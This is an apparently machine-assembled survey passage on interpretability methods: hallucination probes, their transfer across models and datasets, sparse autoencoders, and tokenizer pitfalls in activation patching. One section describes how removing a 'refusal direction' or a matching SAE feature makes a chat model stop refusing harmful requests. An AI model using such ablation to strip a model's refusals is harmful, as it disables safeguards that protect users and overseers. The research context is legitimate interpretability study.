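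Some differences between models may also come from the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured causal effects one input at a time in GPT-2 small and found that the effects varied greatly, even within a single non-factual task. They recommend drawing many new samples from the dataset, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each to see how much the result changes. This would be especially useful for comparisons like that of Choe and colleagues, who used 100 prompts. For PRISM's recall group, resampling whole facts would be better than resampling individual prompts.

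## Do general-purpose labels work as well as labels made from a model's own answers?

General-purpose labels can produce a worse probe even when every label is true. In the 2024 paper that introduced WACK, Simhi and colleagues found that probes trained on a model's own answers always detected that model's errors better than probes trained on general-purpose labels. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the labels, because the model-specific training data also resembled the test data more closely.

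### What generic labels record

A generic dataset for detecting false answers pairs each question with a true answer and a false one. A question about Count Basie's main instrument becomes two examples, one ending in "Piano" and labeled "correct", the other ending in "Trumpet" and labeled "false". The researcher runs every example through the model, records the internal state at the last token of the answer, and trains a probe to separate the correct answers from the false ones.

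Question datasets often include only the correct answer, so researchers have to create a false one. Simhi and colleagues gave Mistral the question and the correct answer, followed by "Incorrect Answer:", and kept the five tokens it generated unless they contained the correct answer. The false answers included that the Nile flows into the Atlantic Ocean and that Saturn has the Great Red Spot.

These labels are true for every model, but they do not record what any model would answer. Llama might never say "Trumpet", or might say it only under certain prompts. The generic dataset also includes questions that a model cannot answer, for which it may store nothing that distinguishes the true answer from the false one.

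Some datasets fall between general-purpose labels and labels made from a model's own answers. For its probes, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs a correct answer with a wrong answer sampled from the model, or with another answer option if the model produced no wrong answer. Most of the false answers may therefore be ones the model would give, but the labels still do not show whether it normally gets the question right.

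### Detecting errors after the answer

Simhi and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the states of each layer. They trained the generic probes on the invented pairs, and the model-specific probes on the model's own correct answers and errors despite knowledge. To make the prompts alike, they put wrongly answered example questions at the start of both sets of prompts. They then tested both kinds of probe on correct answers and errors despite knowledge from the model under study.

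The generic probes were less accurate than the model-specific probes in all three models and on both question collections. Their accuracy varied with the model and the layer, while the model-specific probes stayed relatively accurate. The generic probes also did worse when the probes read the outputs of the MLPs or the attention modules, although these probes were somewhat less accurate overall. Simhi and colleagues plot the comparison as curves over the layers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Their paper *HACK* mentions the same result in a footnote, without figures.

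A plausible reason for the difference is that the false answers arise in different ways. When a model reads "Trumpet" after a question it would have answered with "Piano", the word is unexpected, and a probe can learn to treat unexpected answers as false. In the test set, the model generated every answer itself by taking the most likely next token, so even its wrong answers were not unexpected, and a probe that detects unexpected words would be of little use.

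Invented answers can also differ from true ones in their wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how well a simple text comparison detects false answers without access to a model's internal states. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The text comparison scored between 0.69 and 0.98 on four collections with ready-made true and false answers, but about 0.50 on two collections of freely generated answers.

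The leak is probably smaller in WACK, because Simhi and colleagues attached only one answer at a time. The text comparison uses the reference answer, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu say is part of the prompt in those four collections. Freely generated answers do not guarantee success either. Probes reached an AUC of 0.91 on one of the two such collections, but none of the 22 methods did significantly better than chance on the other.

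Mixing errors from different causes may hurt too. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) detects errors by removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the model's response changes. For Llama, the detector scored 0.910 on questions where a separate test had shown that the model had the relevant knowledge, and 0.794 on the full benchmark. The paper's explanation is that removing a misleading cue can restore the correct answer only if the model knows it. This detector works differently from a probe, but the result supports separating errors caused by ignorance from errors the model makes despite knowing the answer.

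### Detecting errors before the answer

A warning is more useful if it comes before the model has answered. At that point, the probe can read only the model's state at the end of the question, and a generic dataset cannot train such a probe at all. Each question appears twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one. If the researcher cuts off the answers, the two examples become identical but keep opposite labels. With h(q) as the state at the end of question q:

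P(false | h(q)) = 1/2 for every question q

No classifier can beat 50% on these data. In a model-specific dataset, each question has a single label, which records whether the model went on to answer it correctly. The model's state at the end of the question may contain information about whether it will do so.

Simhi and colleagues trained probes on the questions alone with model-specific labels, and these probes predicted better than chance when a model would answer wrongly despite knowing the answer. The probes trained on generic answers performed at chance or below when applied to the model's states before the answer.

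This comparison puts the generic probes at a disadvantage, because they had to work at a position in the text on which they had not been trained. Simhi and colleagues also trained probes on the states after the model's own answers and applied them before the answer. On TriviaQA, some of these probes reached 60% to 70%, depending on the layer and the model, but on Natural Questions they stayed close to chance. Changing the position can therefore destroy the signal even when the labels come from the right model, and only the TriviaQA results suggest that model-specific labels keep some value.

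Later work also finds a signal before the model answers when the labels come from the model's own output. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt will pass the task's tests. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) matches its probes to their use more closely, training a new one for each combination of model and dataset.

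Such a probe may simply be detecting hard questions. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including prompt length and the number of premises, beat every probe on pre-answer states when the test required transfer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit early in a model's reasoning. Among responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple text features. But a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the probe across questions.

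This matters for borrowed labels because difficulty is partly a property of the question. If a probe detects only difficulty, labels that record another model's errors might train it almost as well as labels that record the model's own. This is less likely for errors despite knowledge, since the model can answer all of these questions and different models make mostly different errors on them. But some known questions are harder than others, and Simhi and colleagues compared their probes only with random guessing, so the probes may still be detecting difficulty. Comparing them with a baseline that uses only the text of the question would help to show whether they are.

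### Errors made by a model and errors made by editing

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared natural and artificial errors before WACK. The researchers had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue a conversation using a supplied fact, and describe a restaurant from a list of attributes. They counted a statement as an error if the supplied material did not support it, even if it was true.

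For the sampled errors, the model wrote responses and people marked the unsupported parts. The edited errors began with existing reference responses. For the news articles, CH-Wang and colleagues used a collection of summaries that people had altered by hand. For the other two tasks, they instead altered the supplied material so that the response no longer matched it. For example, they deleted the attribute that identified a place called Clowns as a pub, so the material no longer supported a description of "Clowns pub".

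They trained probes on each kind of error and tested each probe on both kinds. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that contain an error with the share of responses with errors that the probe flags. The coin baseline flags responses at random, at the rate that gives it the best score.

| Task | Test errors | Trained on sampled errors | Trained on edited errors | Coin |
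|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Sampled | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | Sampled | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | Sampled | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| News summaries | Edited | 0.17 | 0.86 | – |
| Conversation | Edited | 0.90 | 0.95 | – |
| Restaurants | Edited | 0.94 | 0.99 | – |

When errors are common, a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging every response. If a share p of the responses contains an error, this scores 2p/(1 + p). Of the sampled restaurant descriptions, 54% contained an error, so flagging all of them would score about 0.70. The probe trained on edited restaurant errors detected edited errors almost perfectly, but on the model's own errors it scored 0.71, barely better than flagging every description.

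The probes here were tested on both sampled and edited errors, whereas in WACK, Simhi and colleagues tested only on the model's own errors. On every task and in both tests, the probe trained on the same kind of error as the test set did better. A mismatch between training and test data would produce this pattern, and it could account for most of the result on the news summaries. For conversations and restaurants, though, training on sampled errors lowered the score by 0.05 on the edited test, while training on edited errors lowered it by 0.11 and 0.19 on the sampled test. On those tasks, training on sampled errors seems to have produced probes that generalize better. The comparison is only approximate, because the share of faulty responses differs between the test sets.

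CH-Wang and colleagues did not separate errors by cause, so we cannot draw conclusions from their results about errors made despite knowledge in particular. The two kinds of data also differed in more than their errors, because the model wrote all the sampled responses, while the edited data started from reference responses.

### Could a mismatch in the data explain the gap?

Detectors often become less accurate when the test examples differ from the training examples, a problem called distribution shift. WACK used the same procedure to make its test examples and its model-specific training examples. The generic probes were trained on text from a different source, so they might have done worse even if nothing was wrong with their labels.

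A probe can fail on a new dataset even when the model stays the same. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. They used two datasets, RAGTruth and SQuAD. RAGTruth contains answers from several models, including Llama-2-7B, in which people marked the hallucinations. SQuAD is a collection of questions about short passages. The researchers had each model write its own answers to these questions and used a larger model to judge them.

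On Llama-2-7B, a linear probe trained and tested on SQuAD had an AUC of 0.686. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD, and one trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth probe also fell to chance on Llama-3-8B, at 0.504. (The paper gives a score of 0.700 for training and testing on SQuAD with that model, but prints practically the same four results for RAGTruth, so one set may be a copying error.)

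Part of this failure comes from RAGTruth's mix of tasks. One of its three tasks is to describe a business from structured data, and 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers to that task contain hallucinations, compared with about half of its answers to the other two. A rule that flags all answers to that task, and only those, has an AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 of a specialised detector. A probe can therefore do well on RAGTruth by recognising the task, which does not help on SQuAD. The mix of tasks does not explain the whole failure, because a probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task scored just 0.509 on SQuAD.

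The published scores may also exaggerate the failure. For most of the Llama-2-7B linear probes, the AUC nearly equals the recall, which would happen if Dubanowska and colleagues had calculated both from yes-or-no decisions, averaged over the two classes, rather than from the probe's scores. A probe could then rank the answers well and still get an AUC of about 0.5 because its cutoff did not suit the new dataset. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports this kind of problem in fine-tuned detectors. A detector trained on RAGTruth tended to flag too few hallucinations, and one trained on another dataset flagged too many when tested on questions where hallucinations were rare. Choosing a new cutoff with a few labelled examples from SQuAD would show how much of the signal remains.

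Whatever the exact size of the drop, these probes did worse on a different dataset even though their labels came from the model's own answers. The weak results of the generic probes in WACK could therefore come from a mismatch between datasets rather than from their labels. The mismatch in WACK was milder, however, because both training sets drew on the same collections of questions and used similar prompts.

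Two further results suggest that mismatch is not the full explanation. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, trained probes on one kind of altered prompt and tested them on another, using the same labelling rule. At layer 15, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, so a modest change in the examples does little harm. This was an easier test than the one given to the generic probes, because the same model still wrote all the answers.

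Mistral wrote the false answers in the generic dataset, so if the source of the text were the main problem, the generic probes should have had an advantage on Mistral. Simhi and colleagues found no such advantage. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found that probes can detect hallucinations in text written by other models. But Mistral invented the generic answers on request, with the correct answer in the prompt, so they may differ from its real mistakes almost as much as from Llama's.

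### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test this directly by training the generic probe on TriviaQA and the model-specific probe on Natural Questions, then testing both on the model's own TriviaQA answers. This would give the generic probe the advantage of training on questions like those in the test. If the model-specific probe still did better, mismatched questions could not explain its lead. If it no longer did better, the original result would look more like a benefit of matching the training data to the test.

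The researcher could also change the generic dataset one step at a time. They would first remove the questions that the model under study cannot answer, then replace Mistral's false answers with any wrong answers from that model, and finally keep only the errors it makes despite knowing the answer. Testing a probe after each step would show whether the improvement comes from the choice of questions, the source of the answers or the cause of the errors.

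The control can be even cleaner for detection before the answer, because no answer text is involved. A researcher could record Llama's states at the end of questions that both Llama and Gemma can answer, then train one probe on those states to predict Llama's errors and another to predict Gemma's. Only the labels would differ. If both probes predicted Llama's errors on new questions equally well, they would be detecting a difficulty that the two models share, and Gemma's labels would work as well as Llama's own. The probe trained on Gemma's labels will probably do worse, since the two models make mostly different errors on questions they can answer.

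## Can text from another source replace the model's own?

Training a probe requires both example text and labels. Text that the model under study generated itself is called on-policy, and text from any other source, such as a web page or another model, is called off-policy. On-policy text is easy to generate, but someone then has to find the false statements in it. Unless researchers can reuse annotated text, they have to repeat that work for every new model.

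Published experiments on reuse changed different things, so their results look contradictory. Some probes detect false statements almost as well in other models' text as in their own model's, while other detectors drop to chance when the model changes. The table shows what the experiments changed, using two models, A and B.

| Experiment | Internal states in training | Training text | Internal states in testing | Test text |
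|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed training text | A's | by B | A's | by A |
| Outside observer | A's | by A or B | A's | by B |
| Moved detector | A's | by A | B's | by B |

Only the experiment that moves a detector between models applies it to the internal states of a model it wasn't trained on. In the other two experiments, model A processes text that model B wrote, and the probe reads A's internal states as usual.

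### Training on another model's text

The strongest evidence for reusing text comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, which covers five chat models, two from the Llama family and one each from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Each model wrote long answers to questions about topics such as medicine, law and famous people's lives. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to check the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer. It labelled a detail as supported only if it found evidence, and the probes learned to predict these labels from the model's internal states.

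The researchers trained linear probes, which read the model's states without changing them, and LoRA probes, which add small trainable components to the model's layers and so change the states they read. LoRA probes were more accurate, with AUCs of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B on one set of long answers, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for linear probes.

The researchers tested borrowed text directly by training a probe on Mistral-Small-24B twice, once with Mistral's own answers and once with answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The AUCs differed by no more than 0.02. This comparison covered only one model, but the main Llama probes also relied heavily on borrowed text. Their training set combined about 25,000 answers from all five models, including 10,000 by Llama-3.1-8B and 9,000 by Llama-3.3-70B, so each probe got about 60% of its training text from other models. The good scores show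 that a probe can work well when other models wrote most of its training text, but they don't show that the borrowed answers helped.

The kind of text seems to matter more than which model wrote it. Linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. All of this text came from the same model, yet changing its format lowered scores more than replacing Llama's answers with Mistral's or the reverse. The comparison is rough because the tests of other models' text used LoRA probes, at least in part, and were made easier by the fact that all five models had answered prompts from the same collection. Researchers who borrow annotated text should therefore look for text that resembles what the probe will judge.

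The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 details agreed with Claude on 84% of them, and Claude caught 81% of the errors deliberately inserted in a test. With labels this noisy in both training sets, a difference of 0.02 is too small to show which set is better.

### Letting one model judge another's text

The same researchers also trained a LoRA probe on each of the five models, using that model's own answers, and tested it on the other four models' answers. The AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for probes tested on their own model's answers. Using one model to check another's answers takes more computation than checking a model's own states as it writes, because the second model has to read everything the first one wrote.

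Probes on larger models were more accurate, and all the probes were more accurate on smaller models' answers. One explanation is that the model being probed compares a statement with facts it has learned. A smaller model may never have learned about an obscure court case that a large model names correctly, so it cannot distinguish the correct name from an invented one. But larger models also get more trainable LoRA components, which may explain part of their advantage.

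The probes may also respond to how a statement looks. An exact page number in a citation is suspicious whoever wrote it, and a probe could learn that without any knowledge of the cited article. Training a classifier on the text alone would show how much of the transfer comes from such cues.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, asked whether another model could find errors better than the model that made them. They tried to detect the first token of each false or unsupported passage. Such tokens are rare, so the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that begin an error, and recall is the share of error beginnings that the detector flags. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of all tokens that begin an error.

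For text by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, a random detector would score 0.024. Classifiers that read SmolLM2's own states scored 0.330 and 0.362, while one that read the states of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) as it processed the same text scored 0.471. Since Gemma 2 is the more capable model, Gupta and Buscaldi also tried the reverse and had SmolLM2 read text by Mistral-7B. They compared five classifiers:

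| Classifier | Reading Mistral's states | Reading SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for valid sequences | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules for valid sequences | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The rules prevent a classifier from marking the middle of an error without marking its beginning. SmolLM2's states gave better results than Mistral's with all three classifiers that used these rules, and worse results with the other two. SmolLM2's best result was 0.021 higher than Mistral's.

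That lead is too small to rely on. The test text contained only 57 error beginnings, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier with one random seed. The choice of layers can also change the score by more than that lead. When they used a random set of SmolLM2's layers instead of the ones their method had selected, the simplest classifier's score on SmolLM2's own text rose from 0.330 to 0.380, so a better choice of layers might have put Mistral ahead. The results make it plausible that a model's own states have no special advantage for finding errors in its text, but they don't establish that another model's states are generally better.

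### Moving a trained detector to another model

A probe's weights are tied to the coordinates in which one model stores information. A linear probe gives a state *h* the score

score = w · h + b

where *w* is a direction that separates true from false statements in model A. Suppose that model B stores exactly the same information with its axes rotated, so that each of its states is *R h* for some rotation *R*. The unchanged probe then computes

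w · (R h) = (Rᵀ w) · h

and so measures a different direction. If the rotation is random and the states have 4,096 dimensions, the new direction will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with the old one. The probe would score close to chance even though model B has all the information it needs.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, usually changes the coordinates much less than training a new model from scratch. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this mild case with an early version of the WACK method by moving detectors between Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned version, Goat-7B. In one dataset, passages contradicted what the models had learned, for example by stating that human cells have two chromosomes. The detector had to predict from the model's internal states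 before the answer whether the answer would match the passage or what the model had learned.

The detector trained on Goat beat chance on every layer of Llama-2 but was much less accurate than one trained on Llama-2. Moving detectors from Llama-2 to Goat gave similar results. So even between such closely related models, a researcher who could train a new detector would lose a lot of accuracy by reusing an old one.

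*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied unrelated models, starting with three of about 8 billion parameters. Their states have the same number of dimensions, so a probe could be moved from one model to another without conversion. Three standard kinds of detector did well on the model they were trained for but fell close to chance on the other two.

The main experiment used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven collections of tasks, including trivia, mathematics and programming. Deng and colleagues trained each detector on two of the families and tested it on the third. The table shows average AUCs.

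| Method | Tested on a new model family | Tested on a new task with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |
| InterrogateLLM, which needs no training | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The ordinary detectors detected errors on an unfamiliar task but not in an unfamiliar model. In the family test, both the text and the internal states came from new models. Other probes worked well on text by new models, so the failure more likely came from the change in internal states. The two columns also involve different training sets, so Deng and colleagues treat the contrast as support for this explanation rather than proof.

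The models' states differ by more than a rotation of coordinates. For each of 5,000 questions, Deng and colleagues listed the ten other questions that produced the most similar states in each model, then compared the lists between models. If one model's states were a rotated version of another's, the lists would be identical. Only 3% to 11% of the entries matched, though this was far more than the 0.2% expected by chance. Part of the difference may come from the answers, because each model wrote its own.

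CHORD is designed to find signals that different models share. It divides each state into blocks, compares blocks from different tokens and layers, and feeds the results to a network that learns which relationships indicate an error. During training, it repeatedly sets one model aside and favours updates that also help on that model. CHORD scored higher than every other method on all 56 combinations of model and task, although its lead over InterrogateLLM was small for programming (0.73 against 0.69).

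That lead requires both parts of the method. CHORD's average fell to 0.71, slightly below InterrogateLLM, without the network that compares blocks, and to 0.73 without the training procedure that sets models aside.

Comparing states worked on the models that Deng and colleagues tested, but it is less clear why. In their preliminary tests, they used the distances between states only as weights for averaging the states. A detector trained on these averages reached 0.62 to 0.67 on another model, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for one trained on the original states. The fact that distances don't change when the axes rotate doesn't fully explain this improvement, because the averages still depend on each model's coordinates.

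Another option is to convert the coordinates before moving the probe. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit a map between the states of two models:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

Here, *M* is a matrix and *c* is a vector. They report that probes transferred through such a map can perform as well as probes trained directly on the new model. Fitting the map requires states from both models on matching text but no labels. The method should work best when the models organise information similarly, as Chen and colleagues found for small and large models. The low overlap between neighbours in *CHORD* suggests that mapping may be harder across model families.

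Someone who can run the new model and read its states can use a simpler method, which is to feed it the old annotated answers, record its states and train a new probe with the old labels. This avoids the annotation costs and the problem of mismatched coordinates. Deng and colleagues' main comparison excludes detectors trained this way, because none of the detectors had training examples from the new family. When the new model's states are available for training, a moved detector would have to beat this simpler method to be worth using.

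### False statements and statements a model knew were false

Reused text works in these experiments because the labels describe the statements, not the model that wrote them, so they stay correct when a different model reads the text. Labels that record whether a model had the correct information when it wrote a false statement do not transfer this way.

For example, Mistral's answer that the Java Trench is in the Pacific Ocean was an error despite knowledge. If Llama gave the same answer, it might do so because it had never learned where the trench is. The answer would then need a different label.

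When Llama processes Mistral's answer, a probe on Llama can use the information about the trench stored in Llama but has no access to the information stored in Mistral. The probe might still predict which facts Mistral has stored by using Llama's as a proxy, since models of similar size store many of the same facts.

The good results for borrowed text do not show that probes can tell whether the writer of a false statement knew it was false. The long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* are labeled only for whether each detail is supported, so errors made from ignorance are mixed with errors made despite knowledge. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked each model five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, so the wrong answers in that set mostly come from ignorance. The LoRA probes' high AUCs there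 (0.97 for the smaller Llama model and 0.98 for the larger one) mainly show that the probes can separate questions a model can answer from questions it cannot.

Behaviour can differ even between a model and its fine-tuned version. In the experiment with contradictory passages, Simhi and colleagues started from the same 13,500 examples for Llama-2 and its fine-tuned version, Goat. Llama-2 answered from memory rather than from the passage in 63% of its labelled examples, and Goat did so in only 29%. (These percentages were calculated from the published counts, and the labelled examples are not all the same for the two models.) Labels based on Llama-2's answers would often be wrong for Goat, although both models can be given the same passages.

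A researcher could easily test this distinction by collecting false answers from Mistral, checking whether Mistral could answer each question correctly under another prompt, and recording Llama's states as it reads the false answers. If a probe on those states can identify the errors Mistral made despite knowing the answer, then the text or the question must give some clue to what Mistral knew. The probe should be compared with one that predicts only whether Llama knows the answer, because that probe could also score fairly well.

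### Text for training sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need text too, but no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each *d* is the direction the SAE learned for one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current state. Most strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a request for something harmful. The SAE learns its features from the states the model produces while reading the training text, so a concept that rarely appears in that text may not get its own feature.

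The 2024 case study *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* showed this with refusals in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier work had found that the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless requests gives a "refusal direction", and that removing this direction makes the model refuse less often. The researchers therefore had a known target to test the SAEs against. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings (32,768 features and 400 million tokens). One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text and documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

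They then tried to reproduce the refusal direction from as few features as possible. A single feature from the chat SAE came closer than 32 features from the Pile SAE. Removing that feature's direction from the model also stopped refusals more effectively than removing that of the Pile SAE's best-matching feature. The Pile SAE's feature seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, often on words such as "bomb", while the chat SAE's feature responded mostly at the end of a harmful request, possibly because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few requests for help with them.

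The chat SAE's advantage did not depend on the model having written the text. An SAE trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, also reproduced the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE. As with the hallucination probes, the kind of text seems to have mattered more than who wrote it.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, which developers had trained further to make the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model itself with the Pile. For this task, then, matching the text mattered more than matching the model version.

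This fits an earlier experiment in which the same researchers moved SAEs between base and chat models. They replaced a model's internal states with the SAE's version of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on text from the Pile. Loss recovered is 100% if the replacement does no harm and 0% if it does as much harm as setting the states to zero. Variance explained measures how closely the SAE reproduces the states.

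| SAE trained on | Used in | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Chat model | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Base model | Chat model | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Base model | Base model | 98.7% | 68.1% |
| Chat model | Base model | 96.8% | 52.6% |

Loss recovered looks almost perfect partly because the baseline, setting the states to zero, is so destructive. The drop in quality is clearer in the variance explained, especially when the chat model's SAE is used in the base model. The researchers also had to leave out some unusually large states, less than 1% of the total, which the moved SAEs could not reproduce. The SAEs did not transfer at all on the first version of Gemma 2B, probably because further training had changed that model's weights far more than usual.

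None of these SAEs learned from text that the model under study had written. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes using only such text. The model receives only the marker that begins every text and generates from there, so the dataset follows the model's own probabilities for each next token. The researchers train two SAEs on this dataset with identical settings but different random seeds, and do the same with other datasets for comparison. One of their main measures is the share of features that both SAEs learn, because a feature that appears with only one seed may reflect the training run more than the model.

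Checking whether two SAEs agree is reasonable, but they can also agree because both miss the same concept. A model that starts from an empty prompt will probably write few harmful requests followed by refusals, so an SAE trained on that text could have the same gap as one trained on the Pile. A researcher studying refusals might then not find the feature they need, even if the features are stable and the model wrote the training text.

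A researcher could separate the two effects using the user prompts in LmSys-Chat-1M. They could have Qwen answer the prompts, train one SAE on its answers and another on the replies already in the collection, and test both on the refusal direction. Both datasets would contain the same prompts, so any consistent difference between the SAEs would have to come from the replies.

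## Do datasets for grammar, copying and arithmetic transfer better than datasets of facts?

Datasets of facts transfer badly mainly because models memorise different facts. In some other tasks, the prompt contains everything a model needs to work out the answer. For example, a model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" without knowing anything about either person. Prompts like this suit more models than prompts about facts do. But tokenizers cause more trouble with these prompts, especially when they contain numbers, and two models can still reach the same correct answer in different ways.

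### Prompts that contain their own answer

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect-object identification (IOI), a task Wang and colleagues introduced in a study of GPT-2 Small. John is the subject, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Researchers usually measure the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

A researcher can generate these prompts by filling templates with random words. Mueller and colleagues made 40,000 of them for MIB from 43 templates, 166 first names and lists of places and objects. A model can't have memorised who gave what to whom in a newly generated sentence.

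The templates can also rule out simple shortcuts. If the indirect object always came first, a model could score perfectly by picking the first name. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) put the indirect object first in half of the prompts and second in the other half, so picking the first name would be right only 50% of the time. Shortcuts are harder to remove from prompts about facts because they depend on what each model associates with a name.

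Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested factual and IOI prompts on the same six models. Of 493 simple facts, 91 passed the filter for the smallest Pythia model and 357 for the largest, but only 84 passed for all three Pythia models. For the three Qwen2.5 models, 230 facts passed for all three. On IOI, all six models preferred the right name on average, so a researcher could use the task with all of them.

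Grammar datasets also work across model sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models on IOI, pronouns, comparisons of years, and subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". By the end of training, all but the weakest model tended to perform about equally well on each task.

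Venkatesh also tested copying with random sequences of the form A B … A, where the next token should be B, and found an exception. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, did worse than random guessing, so these prompts could not show how it copies.

### When the tokenizer breaks a prompt

Many experiments on these tasks use activation patching, which resembles causal tracing but uses an altered version of the prompt instead of random noise. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and copies an internal state from one run into the same position in the other. This makes sense only if the two prompts line up token by token.

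If every word is one token, the sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, including the comma. The second "John" is token 10 and the final "to" is token 14. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps every other word in the same position. If the new name takes two tokens, the final "to" moves to position 15. A patch at position 14, where the model makes its prediction in the original run, would then insert the state from "drink".

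Names split into several tokens also make the model's answer harder to measure. If a tokenizer splits "Marianne" and "Marilyn" so that both begin with the token "Mar", the first token cannot show which name the model gives a higher probability.

This is why MIB uses only single-token names. Mueller and colleagues checked each name in all four of their models by putting it after "I am". Places and objects can be any length because they stay the same in the altered versions of a prompt that MIB uses to find circuits. Xu was stricter and required every word to be a single token in three tokenizers. This made positions comparable across models as well as across versions of a prompt, but left only 42 names, six places and six objects.

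Years cause a different problem. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits, and any number above 32 is valid. Tigges and colleagues score the prediction as:

score = P(33 to 99) − P(00 to 32)

This works if the tokenizer reads "1732" as "17" and "32", because the model then predicts both missing digits as one token. A tokenizer that reads one digit at a time gives the model a different task. If the next digit is 4 or higher, the year is valid, but if it is 3, validity depends on the digit after that:

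P(valid) = P(4 to 9) + P(3) × P(3 to 9, given 3)

The second term requires another run of the model, so the computation now extends over two positions. A circuit found at the first position would cover only part of the decision.

A tokenizer can also encode a whole year as one token. Xu found that all three tokenizers did this with years in the 1900s, so Xu excluded those years. A model that normally receives "1945" as one token will rarely have seen "19" followed by a separate "45", which is the kind of continuation that a prompt ending in "19" requires.

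Arithmetic has the same problem. Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 encode 91, the answer to 27 + 64, as a single token, while Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split it into "9" and "1". If a researcher changes the sum to 26 + 64, making the answer 90, Llama's next token should change, but Gemma's should still be "9", so comparing next tokens would show no difference for Gemma.

| Swap | Lines up if | Stops lining up if |
|---|---|---|
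| "John" for "Mary" | Both names are one token | The tokenizer splits one of them |
| "keys" for "key" | Both forms are one token | The plural needs an extra token |
| "1732" for "1701" | The tokenizer splits both years the same way | It merges one year and splits the other |
| "27" for "7" in a sum | It reads both numbers whole | It reads them digit by digit |

Ordinary questions are harder still. MIB includes school science questions from the ARC collection. These have no common template, so Mueller and colleagues changed only the order or labels of the answer options and did not swap words in the questions.

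### Which models the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaves out

One part of MIB evaluates methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of model components, with the connections between them, that can produce the model's behaviour on a task. The table shows how often each model answered correctly on each task. Brackets mark the model-task pairs that Mueller and colleagues left out of their circuit comparison.

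| Task | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Multiple choice about a colour stated in the prompt | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0.06) |
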